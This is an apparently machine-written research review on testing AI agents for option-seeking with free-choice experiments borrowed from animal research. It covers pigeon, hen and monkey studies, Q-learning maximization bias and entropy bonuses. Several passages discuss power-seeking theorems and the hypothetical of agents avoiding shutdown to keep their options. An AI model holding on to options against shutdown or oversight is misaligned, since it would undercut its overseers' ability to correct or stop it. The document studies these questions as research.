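# Testing AI agents for option-seeking with free-choice and controllability experiments from animal research

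## Intrinsic and instrumental option-seeking in animals and trained agents

Option-seeking is behaviour that keeps several courses of action available where a narrower path would also do. A traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket is seeking options because plans can change. A game-playing program that avoids dead ends because they lose points is also seeking options, in a looser sense. But in laboratory experiments, pigeons, rats, monkeys and people often prefer situations where they can choose, even when choosing earns them nothing extra. Pigeons, for instance, tend to prefer two response keys to one.

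There are two ways to explain an agent that keeps its options open. It may be using an *instrumental strategy*, keeping options because they help it get something else, or did while it was learning. Or it may show *intrinsic valuation*, seeking options for themselves even where they cannot improve any other outcome it pursues. The difference matters in practice for AI agents. An agent that wants options only for what they bring should give them up once a narrower path leads to a better outcome, and a designer can often arrange for it to do so. An agent that values options for themselves will give them up only if the narrower path is better by some margin, and it may hold on to them in situations its designer never considered. The usual example is being switched off.

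An agent's success at a task does not show whether it seeks options for their own sake or as a means to something else. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, borrow the word *equifinality* for this problem. Two negotiators can win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, and nobody could tell from the discount who used which method. In one of their engineering examples, a controller whose output could only be fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, though the same behaviour can damage a physical machine. To learn why an agent keeps options open, an experimenter has to change the situation so that the two explanations predict different behaviour.

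### The vocabulary of the experiments

In the basic experiment, the subject first picks one of two options. The *free-choice option* leads to a stage where the subject can choose between two or more actions, such as pressing one of two levers. The *forced-choice option* leads to a stage with a single lever, or with two levers of which the apparatus picks one. If both options give the same reward and the subject takes the free-choice option more often than chance, it shows a *free-choice preference*. The experimenter can then reduce the reward on the free-choice side until the subject takes both options equally often. The *price of choice* is the reward the subject gives up at that point by taking the free-choice option.

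Language-model researchers use the term "forced choice" differently. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), it means a question that the model must answer with A or B. An animal psychologist would call that a free choice, because the model picks the answer.

*Control* is the degree to which outcomes depend on what the subject does. A subject can have a choice without control. For example, if two levers each deliver a reward half the time, the subject can choose between them, but its choice doesn't change its chance of a reward. A *reversible action* is one after which the subject can get back to the earlier state, such as opening a door but not breaking a vase.

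In AI, a *reward* is a number that scores an agent's latest action or the state it has just reached. A *policy* is the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. A *value estimate* is the agent's forecast of future reward from a given state or action.

### Two kinds of agent, and what "intrinsic" means for each

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts by acting more or less at random. A training algorithm then adjusts its weights, the numbers inside its neural network, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The experimenter typically builds the agent's whole world and sets the reward. Such an agent has a large advantage over a pigeon as an experimental subject because its life history is recorded.

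A language-model agent is a language model connected to an environment in which it acts by writing text. Its weights come mainly from training to predict human writing, with further training on ratings and rewards. It can also learn within a prompt, changing its choices in response to a record of earlier trials while its weights stay the same. The model was very likely trained on text about operant chambers, and perhaps about the finding that people like to choose, so a preference for choice could be imitation. Its behaviour also depends on much besides its weights. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists system instructions, safety tuning, tool access and memory among the things that may substantially alter an artificial agent's apparent psychological profile. Most of these have no counterpart in animal subjects.

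The clearest case of such an agent valuing options "for themselves" is when its training directly rewards keeping them. Some reinforcement learning objectives include a bonus for keeping actions varied, and anyone can find that bonus by reading the code. Such a reward is harder to check for in language models, because part of their training signal comes from human judgements, and the code doesn't show whether the raters favoured answers that kept possibilities open.

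An agent whose reward had no such bonus could instead learn to assign a higher value to the free-choice stage than to anything the stage leads to. In many reinforcement learning agents, the experimenter can read that value estimate directly. Language models generally have no such read-out, so researchers infer their values from their choices, which is unreliable. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, oversight and similar topics. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, they judged 5 to show coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found consistent preferences when models chose between outcomes. But when they offered the preferred outcomes as incentives for essays, translations and other writing, the writing was no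 better than with dispreferred outcomes or no incentive.

In the remaining, behavioural sense, an agent values choice intrinsically if, in a setting unlike its training, it keeps taking the free-choice option when doing so cannot increase its reward. Animal experiments measure intrinsic valuation in this sense, and it is the only one of these meanings that applies equally to a pigeon, a reinforcement learning agent and a language model. It is also the most ambiguous, because a habit learned earlier can produce the same choices as a real preference for choosing.

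### Why an agent with no taste for options would keep them open

The best-known formal result on instrumental option-seeking is due to Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They worked with finite Markov decision processes, which are model worlds with a finite list of states, a list of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows which action. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as that function allows. Their measure of power at a state *s* is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

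POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the best total reward obtainable from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The measure excludes *R*(*s*), the reward of the state the agent already occupies. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

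An extra option can raise an agent's average reward because it lets the agent avoid a worse outcome. Suppose the reward of every state is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states takes the better one, which has an average reward of 2/3. (The chance that both draws fall below *x* is *x*², so the better draw has density 2*x*, and its average is the integral of *x* · 2*x* from 0 to 1.) The second option therefore adds 1/6 to the average reward.

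The theorem is a counting argument. Suppose an agent can go left into a small room or right into a room that contains a copy of the small one plus something extra. If a reward function makes left the best move, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies makes right the best move. Every reward function that makes left optimal therefore has a partner that makes right optimal, and some that make right optimal have no such partner. In this sense, "most" reward functions make it optimal to go where there are more options. Turner and colleagues extended the argument to shutdown for agents that maximize long-run average reward. A shut-down agent stays in one state for ever, and under most reward functions it could have got a higher average reward elsewhere.

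Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the counting argument predicts little about a particular agent. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent values being shut down at 3, the two states of the left room at 2 each, and the two main states of the right room at 1 each, so it shuts itself down. Many rearrangements of those values would have sent it into one of the rooms, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the counting argument, most agents should now enter it. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them alike, then the argument is wrong to rely on the number of states.

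The proof is also limited to optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) pointed out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and extended the analysis to a wider range of decision rules. An action can also lead to a state with more power and still be less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and has a 1/3 probability of being optimal, while the other leads to a state with power 2/3 and has a 2/3 probability of being optimal.

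### What equal payoffs take away

These limits matter little for this experiment, because the theorem's main use here is to identify the instrumental reason for seeking options, which a test has to remove. Dreamland is already close to a free-choice experiment because it has many states that are all worth the same. Suppose the single lever on the forced-choice side and each of the two levers on the free-choice side give the same reward, *r*. Both sides are then worth *r*. The gain of 1/6 in the random example came from picking the better of two unequal draws, so there is no such gain here.

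Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees instead of Markov decision processes and reaches the same conclusion. An agent that maximizes expected utility ranks each branch by the best prospect it contains, and if two branches tie, it may take either. An optimal agent with a known reward is therefore indifferent between a free-choice and a forced-choice option of equal payoff. If an agent prefers the free-choice option under those conditions, the theorem cannot explain that preference.

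The conditions take some work to arrange. The agent must have learned that the payoffs are equal, since an agent that is still unsure has good reason to want two levers. The payoffs must also stay equal, because otherwise a second lever is useful in case the first becomes less rewarding. The free-choice side must not be quicker, easier or more informative than the other side.

When the free-choice and forced-choice options give equal rewards, an optimal agent may take either, and it may take the same one every time. A program that breaks ties in favour of the first item on a list will therefore appear to prefer choice whenever the free-choice option comes first. Swapping the positions controls for that bias. A more general remedy is to make the free-choice option slightly less rewarding. If the forced-choice option gives a reward of 1.00 and the free-choice option gives 0.99, an optimal agent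 with no preference for choosing will take the forced-choice option.

Real agents are not optimal, though. Their value estimates contain errors, and training can leave them with habits that have stopped being useful, such as collecting keys they no longer need. A preference for free choice when rewards are equal rules out one important explanation, but ruling out estimation errors and leftover habits takes further controls.

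### Animal tasks given to AI agents

Borrowing apparatus from animal laboratories is an established practice in AI. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a small simulated arena and a competition that tested agents on tasks inspired by animal cognition research. The competition drew more than 60 entrants. Its test set has 300 tasks in three variants each, ranging from simple food retrieval to causal reasoning with tools. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* compared the best entries with children aged 6 to 10, and the children did significantly better overall.

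Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, described an updated version of the arena and built an operant chamber in it, where the agent had to press a button and then fetch the reward that appeared. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to press the button without a graded series of easier lessons, and even with them its scores were statistically no different from random action. Dreamer-v3, a more recent algorithm, did learn. PPO's failure matters for preference tests because an agent that has not learned what the button does cannot express a preference about buttons. The second level of the 900-task set includes what its makers call "forced- and free-choice configurations", such as Y-shaped mazes, but they describe no task in which the agent picks between having a choice and not having one.

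A year later, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models of that time in the same arena. The models steered the agent through 40 of the tasks by writing short commands, and they did worse than children.

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue for borrowing methods from animal research because AI researchers are now making mistakes that researchers of animal minds have already made and learned to avoid. One is to miss an ability because the test does not suit the subject. Early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, but the container used to move the reward had distracted them. Similarly, language models have had trouble with long sums partly because they receive digits in groups. The opposite mistake is to see an ability that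 is not there, as with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading unconscious cues from its owner. Either mistake could occur in free-choice experiments. A model may pass over the free-choice option because it has misread the instructions, or take it because the word "choose" in a prompt has pleasant associations in human writing.

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) is the closest approach so far to a rodent laboratory for language models. It turns nine classic rodent experiments, including the T-maze, the radial arm maze and the operant chamber, into grids drawn in text characters. The model can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. It gets the same instructions for every task, with no hint of the goal, which it has to work out from the rewards. Between moves it can keep up to 500 characters of notes. Bugaud tested thirteen models. The scores below are each model's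 average success over the nine tasks, using the best of three ways of drawing the grid.

| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, best open-weight model | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random actions | 38.0% |

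The comparison with rodents is loose because Bugaud estimated the animal figures from published learning curves, and those figures describe animals at the end of several training sessions. The scores do show that good language models can learn an unfamiliar apparatus from reward alone, which a free-choice test requires. Two details of the benchmark matter more for such a test. The same model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% as Bugaud varied the prompt, the length of the history and the number of moves per turn, so a preference measured under a single interface would be weak evidence of a general preference. The instructions also tell the model that its "only goal is to maximize cumulative reward", which amounts to telling it not to give up reward for the chance to choose, even if it would otherwise do so.

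CheeseBench has no task in which an agent chooses between a free-choice option and a forced-choice one. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study in which a trained AI agent of either kind chose repeatedly between two such options with equal payoffs, with controls for position and a measure of how much payoff the agent would give up for the free choice. Several experiments come close. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), language models completed free-choice and forced-choice trials on slot machines, but the experimenters decided which kind came next and measured learning. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) offered Claude models a choice between coins and reading matter they liked, which measures how much the models value the content, not how much they value choosing. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*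 (2026) compares copies of a model whose rewards depended on their answers with copies whose rewards did not. It measures how the copies learn, and no copy could pick its own condition.

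## Pigeons choosing between two keys and one

In a two-stage free-choice experiment in 1970, the psychologists Voss and Homzie found that rats preferred an option that led to a further choice over one that didn't, and concluded that choosing has value in itself. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, a much later study, credits them with popularizing the two-stage design but describes their conclusion as open to debate. Most animal studies since then have used pigeons, and many were designed to rule out more mundane explanations, such as a liking for lights.

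### Concurrent chains

Psychologists call the pigeon version *concurrent chains*, because the bird has two sequences open to it at the same time and each sequence has two links. Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, used a chamber with six keys, which are small discs that light up and register pecks. Two white keys at the bottom made up the first stage, and four coloured keys above them made up the second. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to choose*, repeated the experiment with hens and gives the timings of the original:

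1. Both white keys light up, and the bird pecks at either of them as much as it likes.
2. Each white key has its own timer, which runs out at irregular intervals, 30 seconds on average. The bird's next peck on that key turns off the white lights and starts the second stage that belongs to it.
3. On the free-choice side, two keys light up, and either can produce food. On the forced-choice side, only one key lights up.
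4. On both sides, the first peck after 20 seconds brings the same amount of food. Then the white keys light up again.

The share of first-stage pecks on each white key measures the bird's preference. Each timer keeps running while the bird pecks at the other key, so the bird loses little food by favouring one key, and even a slight preference can show. Second-stage pecks don't count, because a pigeon will peck quickly at a key that gives food only for quick pecking, whether or not it would prefer the other option.

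Pigeons also tend to favour one white key for no obvious reason, so the experimenter has to swap the sides. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, illustrate the calculation with a bird that makes 64% of its pecks on the left when option A is behind the left key and 28% when A is behind the right key. The difference, 36 percentage points, is the effect of A. The midpoint, 46%, is roughly the share of left pecks the bird would make if the two sides were equal. In their own experiment the sides swapped many times within a session, and circles or plus signs on the white keys signalled which arrangement was in force. Swapping is important because free-choice preferences are small, typically 10 percentage points or less, and a drifting side bias can easily hide them.

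### Controls for lights, information and key area

Catania's first experiment used three pigeons. The two-key stage switched sides seven times for each bird, and by Goldsmith's count, pecking shifted in the predicted direction in 20 of the 21 switches.

But the free-choice side also had two lights, and the other side had one. To check whether the birds simply liked lights, Catania kept both keys lit but made only one of them work. The keys had different colours, so the control confounded the number of lights with information, because the pigeons could now tell from the colours which key worked. They preferred a stage where colour marked the working key to one where both keys looked the same. When both keys worked, they showed no such preference for different colours, so they weren't just drawn to colourful displays.

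Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, gave the free-choice and forced-choice sides the same number of lights, the same two colours and the same amount of information. They lit four keys on each side. Green keys could produce food and red keys never did. The free-choice side had three green keys and one red, and the forced-choice side had one green and three red. Information is measured here in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If the odd-coloured key is equally likely to be in any of the four places, finding it resolves log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whether it is the only red key or the only green one.

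The pigeons still consistently preferred free choice. Goldsmith describes four birds that waited 10, 20 and then 30 seconds for food, and in two of them the preference grew as the wait got longer. Catania, de Souza and Ono suggest that this could happen if the start of a free-choice stage is slightly rewarding in itself. That reward would arrive immediately, while the food comes later, so a longer wait for food would increase the share of the stage's total appeal that comes from the choice.

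Three green keys are also three signs of food, and pigeons might prefer them for that reason. Catania, de Souza and Ono consider this explanation implausible because the preference doesn't reliably grow as experimenters add alternatives.

Two keys of the same size also give a pigeon twice as much area to peck as one. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, varied the number and size of the keys separately. Their pigeons typically preferred a standard key to a small one but were indifferent between a standard key and a large one. The large key's extra area didn't attract them, so area is unlikely to explain why pigeons prefer two standard keys to one. The preference for choice had limits, since the pigeons usually preferred one standard key to two small ones.

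### An alternative the pigeons almost never used

Catania, de Souza and Ono tested whether a second option matters to pigeons that would nearly always choose the first. They taught five birds, one key at a time, that green produced food after 20 seconds, yellow after 40 seconds, and red never. Then they let the birds choose between a free-choice stage with green and yellow keys and a forced-choice stage with green and red keys. Each stage ended with the first food delivery, so a bird that pecked green got its food after 20 seconds in either stage and had no use for yellow.

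The birds behaved almost identically in the two stages. They typically pecked yellow at well under 1% of the rate for green, and all the food came from green. Their preference still shifted towards the side with the yellow key, though only slightly in two birds and briefly in another. A further comparison of green alone against green and red gave no sign that the birds were avoiding red.

The typical effect was a split of about 52.5% to 47.5% in favour of free choice. Catania, de Souza and Ono compare this to the split that might result if one side delivered food 52.5 times an hour and the other 47.5, a difference of about 10%. This gives a rough idea of how much the birds valued the choice, but it doesn't measure how much food they would give up for it, because nobody reduced the food on the free-choice side.

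This result calls for caution, partly because yellow had a history of producing food and red did not, so the sight of yellow could have been pleasant even to a bird that never meant to peck it. The statistical evidence is also weak. Ten of twelve shifts went in the predicted direction, which would happen about 2% of the time if each shift were independent and equally likely to go either way. But consecutive shifts in the same bird aren't independent, because a single unusually high condition makes both the move into it and the move out of it look right. The published figure also leaves out two more pigeons, one because of equipment faults and one because its strong side preference masked everything else. Catania, de Souza and Ono defend this by comparing their birds to preparations in biology, some of which fail and get discarded. That may be reasonable for pigeons. But training runs for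 AI agents are easy to repeat, and an experimenter who discarded runs after seeing their preferences could produce almost any result, so the rule for excluding runs has to be set before the preferences are seen.

### Favourite keys and recent experience

*The freedom to choose may be an artifact* (2026) casts more doubt on the basic finding. In its experiment with eleven pigeons, every second-stage key produced a reward half the time. Three birds preferred the choice, seven were roughly indifferent, and one preferred no choice. Two of the three that preferred the choice also strongly preferred one key position in the second stage.

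A favourite position could produce a free-choice preference by itself. Suppose food from the favourite key is worth 1 to a bird and the same food from the other key is worth 0.9. With both keys lit, the bird always gets 1. If the single key on the forced-choice side is in the favourite position half the time, that side is worth 0.95 on average. The bird would then be right to prefer two keys, and its preference would be an instrumental strategy. Catania and Sagvolden had already raised a similar possibility in 1980: animals may learn that whatever they prefer at the moment is more often available when they have a choice. (They also thought that evolution might have favoured animals that prefer free choice.)

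Rotating the colours and positions of the keys doesn't solve this problem. In the second stage, some of Goldsmith's hens preferred a colour and others a position. Goldsmith argues that these preferences can't have affected the result because the procedure varied both. But the favourite was always available on the free-choice side and only sometimes on the forced-choice side. The experiment with the unused yellow key controls for this better, because both sides always had the favourite, the green key, in the same middle position.

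Ono (2004), in *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice*, found that recent experience can influence pigeons' preferences more than the number of keys does. Before the test, some pigeons had only one-key stages on both sides, some had only two-key stages, and others had a mixture of the two across sessions. In the test, their preferences shifted quickly towards whichever kind of stage they had not met recently. The shift was slower when stages led to a reward only half the time.

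Goldsmith's hens show how experience and preference can reinforce each other. In the first experiment, six hens shifted in the predicted direction 38 times out of 42, compared with about 21 expected by chance. But the two timers were independent, so a hen that favoured one side could collect more food there. Goldsmith then linked the timers so that when one ran out, the other paused until the hen had collected what was waiting. This kept visits to the two sides about equal, and the count fell to 33 of 42. In a third experiment, Goldsmith shortened the first-stage timers from 30 seconds to 10, expecting a stronger preference, but the count fell again to 28. The average change in a hen's pecking from one condition to the next was as high as 0.127 in the first experiment and at most 0.037 in the third.

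Goldsmith attributes the first drop to the linked timers, which made the hens keep pecking on the forced-choice side. That is plausible, but the same hens went through all three experiments in the same order, so they may have got used to having two keys.

### Monkeys offered their own earlier choices

All the controls so far require the experimenter to guess what else the animal might like about the free-choice side. In *Do monkeys choose to choose?*, Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014) used a method that needs much less guessing. Their capuchin and rhesus monkeys did sets of tasks on a computer. Each trial began with a choice between two icons. One let the monkey decide the order of the tasks, and the other let the computer decide.

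The monkeys preferred to choose the order themselves. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) reports that this preference held even when the computer replayed each monkey's own earlier selections. The monkeys were therefore probably not just avoiding orders they disliked.

Replay is the strongest of these controls because the experimenter doesn't have to know what the animal prefers. If the animal likes to do easy tasks first, likes variety, or follows some pattern nobody has noticed, the record will include that preference and the replay will reproduce it on the other side. Replay therefore controls for these preferences together, and separately for each animal, while the two-key experiments have to control for them one at a time.

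Replay still has two gaps. An order that suited a monkey last week may not suit it today, so replay matches the animal's usual preferences rather than its preferences at that moment. Choosing may also improve performance on the tasks that follow. Englund and Cronin describe another experiment in which capuchins did better on their tasks when they had chosen the order, even compared with an assigned order that matched their established preferences. If the monkeys earn food for correct answers, this improvement would get them more food on the free-choice side, although the tasks are the same. An experimenter should therefore compare the rewards the subject earned on each side as well as the rewards on offer.

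Englund and Cronin interpret the monkey results as evidence that animals enjoy choosing for its own sake. In one of those results, capuchins picked a less-liked icon to stop it from vanishing. The replay result supports this interpretation more directly than any of the pigeon results do. But animals don't prefer choice in every procedure. Perdue and colleagues mention pigeons that chose not to have a choice in a task that tested self-control.

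### The same design for an AI agent

An AI agent can make one first-stage decision per trial and repeat the trial thousands of times, so the test needs no timers or hours of pecking. The version below uses Catania and Sagvolden's three-to-one arrangement, but replaces the green and red keys with open and locked buttons.

```
First stage
├── press 1 → free-choice stage (3 open buttons, 1 locked)
│             ├── open button → reward r
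│             ├── open button → reward r
│             └── open button → reward r
└── press 2 → forced-choice stage (1 open button, 3 locked)
              └── open button → reward r
```

Pigeons soon stopped pecking dead keys, but many reinforcement learning agents keep a little randomness in their actions, so they would sometimes press locked buttons. If each of these presses wasted a step, an agent that pressed a random button one time in ten would waste 7.5% of its presses on the forced-choice side and only 2.5% on the free-choice side, which would give it a good reason to prefer free choice. The program can avoid this by treating a press on a locked button as a press on an open one.

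The program can also improve on the monkeys' replay. It can save the agent's exact state, run a copy through the free-choice stage to see which button it presses, and leave that button open on the forced-choice side. This matches the agent's preference at that moment, which nobody can do with a monkey. But an agent with a favourite button will keep finding the open button in the same place, which makes the forced-choice side more predictable. A second version with random positions would show whether that makes a difference.

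These are the things to match between the two sides:

| Match | What a mismatch could do | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent picks the side that pays better or more reliably | Same amount and same odds, then compare what the agent actually earned |
| Delay | The agent picks the side that pays sooner | Same time from the first press to the reward |
| Number of steps | At a discount rate of 0.99, one extra step takes 1% off a side's value | Same number of actions, or of turns for a language model |
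| Observation size | The agent responds to a bigger or wordier display | Same image size or length of text |
| Number of labels | The agent responds to how many buttons it sees | Four buttons and two kinds of mark on both sides |
| Information | The agent prefers the display that tells it more | Same uncertainty about where the odd button is |
| Favourite buttons | Only the free-choice side always offers the favourite | Replay from a copy |
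| Exposure in training | The agent prefers what is new, or what it has practised | Same number of compulsory visits to each side before the test |

Delay is harder to match for language models than for birds. Goldsmith's hens usually took longer to make their first peck when two keys were lit, but this didn't delay their food, which came no earlier than 20 seconds into the stage. A language model may similarly write more before choosing among three buttons than before pressing the only open one. If longer output is penalized in any way, the program should make the penalty the same for both options.

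Exposure is easier to control. An experimenter can freeze an agent's weights before the test, so that visiting one side more often can't strengthen the preference for it. A language model can make each choice in a new run, with the same record of past trials in its prompt. Goldsmith had to link the timers to keep the hens' visits equal, and the preference shrank, but frozen agents don't need linked timers.

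Ties remain a problem because many reinforcement learning agents take whichever action has the highest value estimate, and two learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. If the estimate for the free-choice side is higher by even one part in a million, such an agent will choose that side every time. Its choices would look like an overwhelming preference, although a tiny reduction in that side's reward would reverse them. Swapping the sides doesn't remove the difference between the estimates.

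For these agents, the experimenter should count agents instead of choices. If a hundred agents train from different random starting points and about half end up preferring each side, the preferences are probably noise. The amount of reward each agent will give up to have a choice shows how strong its preference is.

Agents that choose at random in proportion to how good each option looks are more like pigeons. Under a common rule, the probability of taking the free-choice option is

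p = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*τ*))

where *d* is the difference in estimated value between the two options and *τ*, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. A pigeon-sized preference of 52.5% corresponds to *d* = 0.1*τ*. Detecting it takes patience: about 3,100 independent choices for an 80% chance of telling it apart from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. That is a small job for software. But a large sample only removes random error, and some learning algorithms push value estimates in the same direction in nearly every agent they train.

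## Reinforcement learning agents that favour choice without valuing it

Q-learning is the best-known algorithm of this kind. A Q-learning agent keeps a value estimate, called a Q-value, for every action in every state. After each action, it moves that action's Q-value a little towards the sum of the reward received and the discounted value of the new state. It estimates a state's value as the highest Q-value among the actions available there.

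Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning includes a task that this rule gets wrong, and Zhu and Rigotti (2021) ran it again in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*. The agent starts in state A. If it goes right, the episode ends with a reward of 0. If it goes left, it gets 0 and arrives in state B, where it can choose from several actions. Each action ends the episode and pays a random, normally distributed reward that averages −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average, whatever the agent does in B.

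The agents acted at random 10% of the time, so even a perfect learner would go left in 5% of episodes. Over 10,000 runs, the Q-learning agents at first went left much more often than right, and eventually went left about 5 percentage points more often than the unavoidable 5%. With Double Q-learning, a variant that estimates the value of actions differently, the excess was only about 1 point. Nothing in either algorithm rewards having more actions, though an observer who saw only the early choices might conclude that the agents were giving up 0.1 in reward for the chance to choose in B.

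### Why the best of several estimates is too high

The agents went left because of *maximization bias*, the overestimate that results from taking the highest of several noisy value estimates. Let X₁ to Xₙ be an agent's estimates for *n* actions, each correct on average. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for any particular action, so its average can't be lower than that action's average either. This is true of the best action too, and therefore

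E[max X] ≥ max E[X]

The two sides are equal only if a best action always has the highest estimate. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* relates the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

Suppose every lever in a free-choice experiment gives rewards with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has tried each lever 25 times. Each estimate of a lever's mean reward then has a typical error of *s* = 1/√25 = 0.2. The higher of two estimates equals their average plus half the distance between them. Their average is unbiased, so the higher estimate is too high on average by half the expected distance. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of *s*√2, and its expected size is *s*√2 × √(2/π) = 2*s*/√π. The bias is half of that, *s*/√π, or about 0.11.

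The agents therefore overestimate the value of the free-choice stage by 0.11 with two levers and by 0.21 with four. A forced-choice stage with one lever has no bias, because there is no maximum to take, so the agents' average price of choice would be about 0.11 with two levers against one.

Matching the rewards makes this problem worse. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, note that the bias is particularly large when the true values are nearly equal. If one lever were clearly better than the others, it would usually have the highest estimate, so errors in the other estimates would matter less.

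*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task that is almost a free-choice experiment. The agent picks one of two sides, each leading to its own set of actions with normally distributed rewards. The paper's lower bound on the overestimation bias increases with the noise and the number of actions, and is zero for a single action. The paper also points out that overestimation does no harm if it raises every value by the same amount, since the best action stays the same. In a free-choice experiment, however, it raises only the value of the side that offers a choice.

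Counting agents instead of choices doesn't expose the bias. With two levers on the free-choice side and one on the other, a trained agent estimates the value of all three with equally large errors, so each lever is equally likely to have the highest estimate. About two thirds of agents will therefore prefer the free-choice side. More practice doesn't change this fraction, because it shrinks all three errors together. If the agents visit the two sides equally often, the single lever gets twice as many trials as each of the others, and the fraction rises to about 70%. Most pigeons show smaller preferences than these.

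The calculation assumes that the agent tries all the levers on a side equally often. An agent that mostly presses its current favourite corrects overestimates of a lever's value sooner than underestimates, so its bias will usually be smaller.

In longer tasks the bias can also build up. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which an overestimated value inflates the estimates for earlier actions. In an extreme case, Van Hasselt's roulette experiment, the agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with $0. Every bet led back to the same table. With a discount rate of 0.95, an overestimate that recurs at every step can grow to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times its size. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Lowering the learning rate more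 slowly reduced this to about $9.60, which is still far too high.

### What removes maximization bias

If maximization bias is the whole explanation, the preference should respond to three changes.

If a lever always gives the same reward, a simple agent that stores one value per action in a table soon learns the correct value, which leaves no estimation errors to bias the maximum. Zhu and Rigotti found little difference between the algorithms in a grid world when the rewards varied little. Fixing the rewards works less reliably for agents that use neural networks, whose estimates contain errors even when the rewards don't vary.

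With 2,500 trials per lever instead of 25, the reward the agent appears willing to give up for a choice falls from 0.11 to 0.011, but only if the learning rate also falls. An agent with a constant learning rate of 0.1, as in the textbook task, weights recent rewards so heavily that its estimates are never more accurate than an average of 19 trials. A bias of about 0.13 therefore remains however long it trains.

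Double Q-learning keeps two sets of Q-values and trains them on separate experiences. The agent uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. Lucky rewards from a lever can therefore inflate its value in one set without inflating it in the other. Van Hasselt showed that this removes the overestimation bias completely when all the actions have the same reward distribution, so the agents should split about evenly between the two sides.

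Double estimators can cause the opposite error when the levers differ. Suppose one lever gives 0.2 less reward on average than the other, and each set of estimates is based on 25 trials per lever. The worse lever will have the higher estimate in the first set about 24% of the time, so the stage's value, taken from the second set, will be too low by about 0.05 on average. An agent like this could seem to dislike having a choice.

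Other remedies are less complete. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) notes that averaging several sets of Q-values reduces the bias in proportion to their number but never removes it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Double DQN, the usual neural-network version of Double Q-learning, doesn't remove all estimation error either. Values can also be inflated because an agent learns more from good news than from bad, and none of these methods is meant to correct that.

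### The entropy bonus

Many reinforcement learning agents have a second reason to favour choice, and more accurate learning doesn't remove it. Their training objective includes an *entropy bonus*, which rewards them for keeping their actions random so that they continue to explore. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard form. At each step the agent gets

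*r* + α*H*

where *r* is the ordinary reward, α is the weight of the bonus, and *H* is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one particular action. With *n* actions it is highest when they are all equally likely, and it then equals ln *n*.

If all *n* actions give reward *r*, the agent loses nothing by choosing among them at random, so the stage is worth *r* + α ln *n*. A stage with one action is worth only *r*. With α = 0.2, two levers are worth 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.14 more than one, and four are worth 0.28 more. The agent would correctly give up as much as 0.14 of ordinary reward to reach the stage with two levers instead of one.

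Such an agent also picks between the two sides at random, using the rule given earlier for agents with a temperature, which here is α. The difference in value is α ln 2, so with no discounting the agent takes the free-choice option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ln 2)) = 2/3. The weight α cancels out. Two routes lead to the reward through the free-choice side and one through the other, and the agent takes all three equally often.

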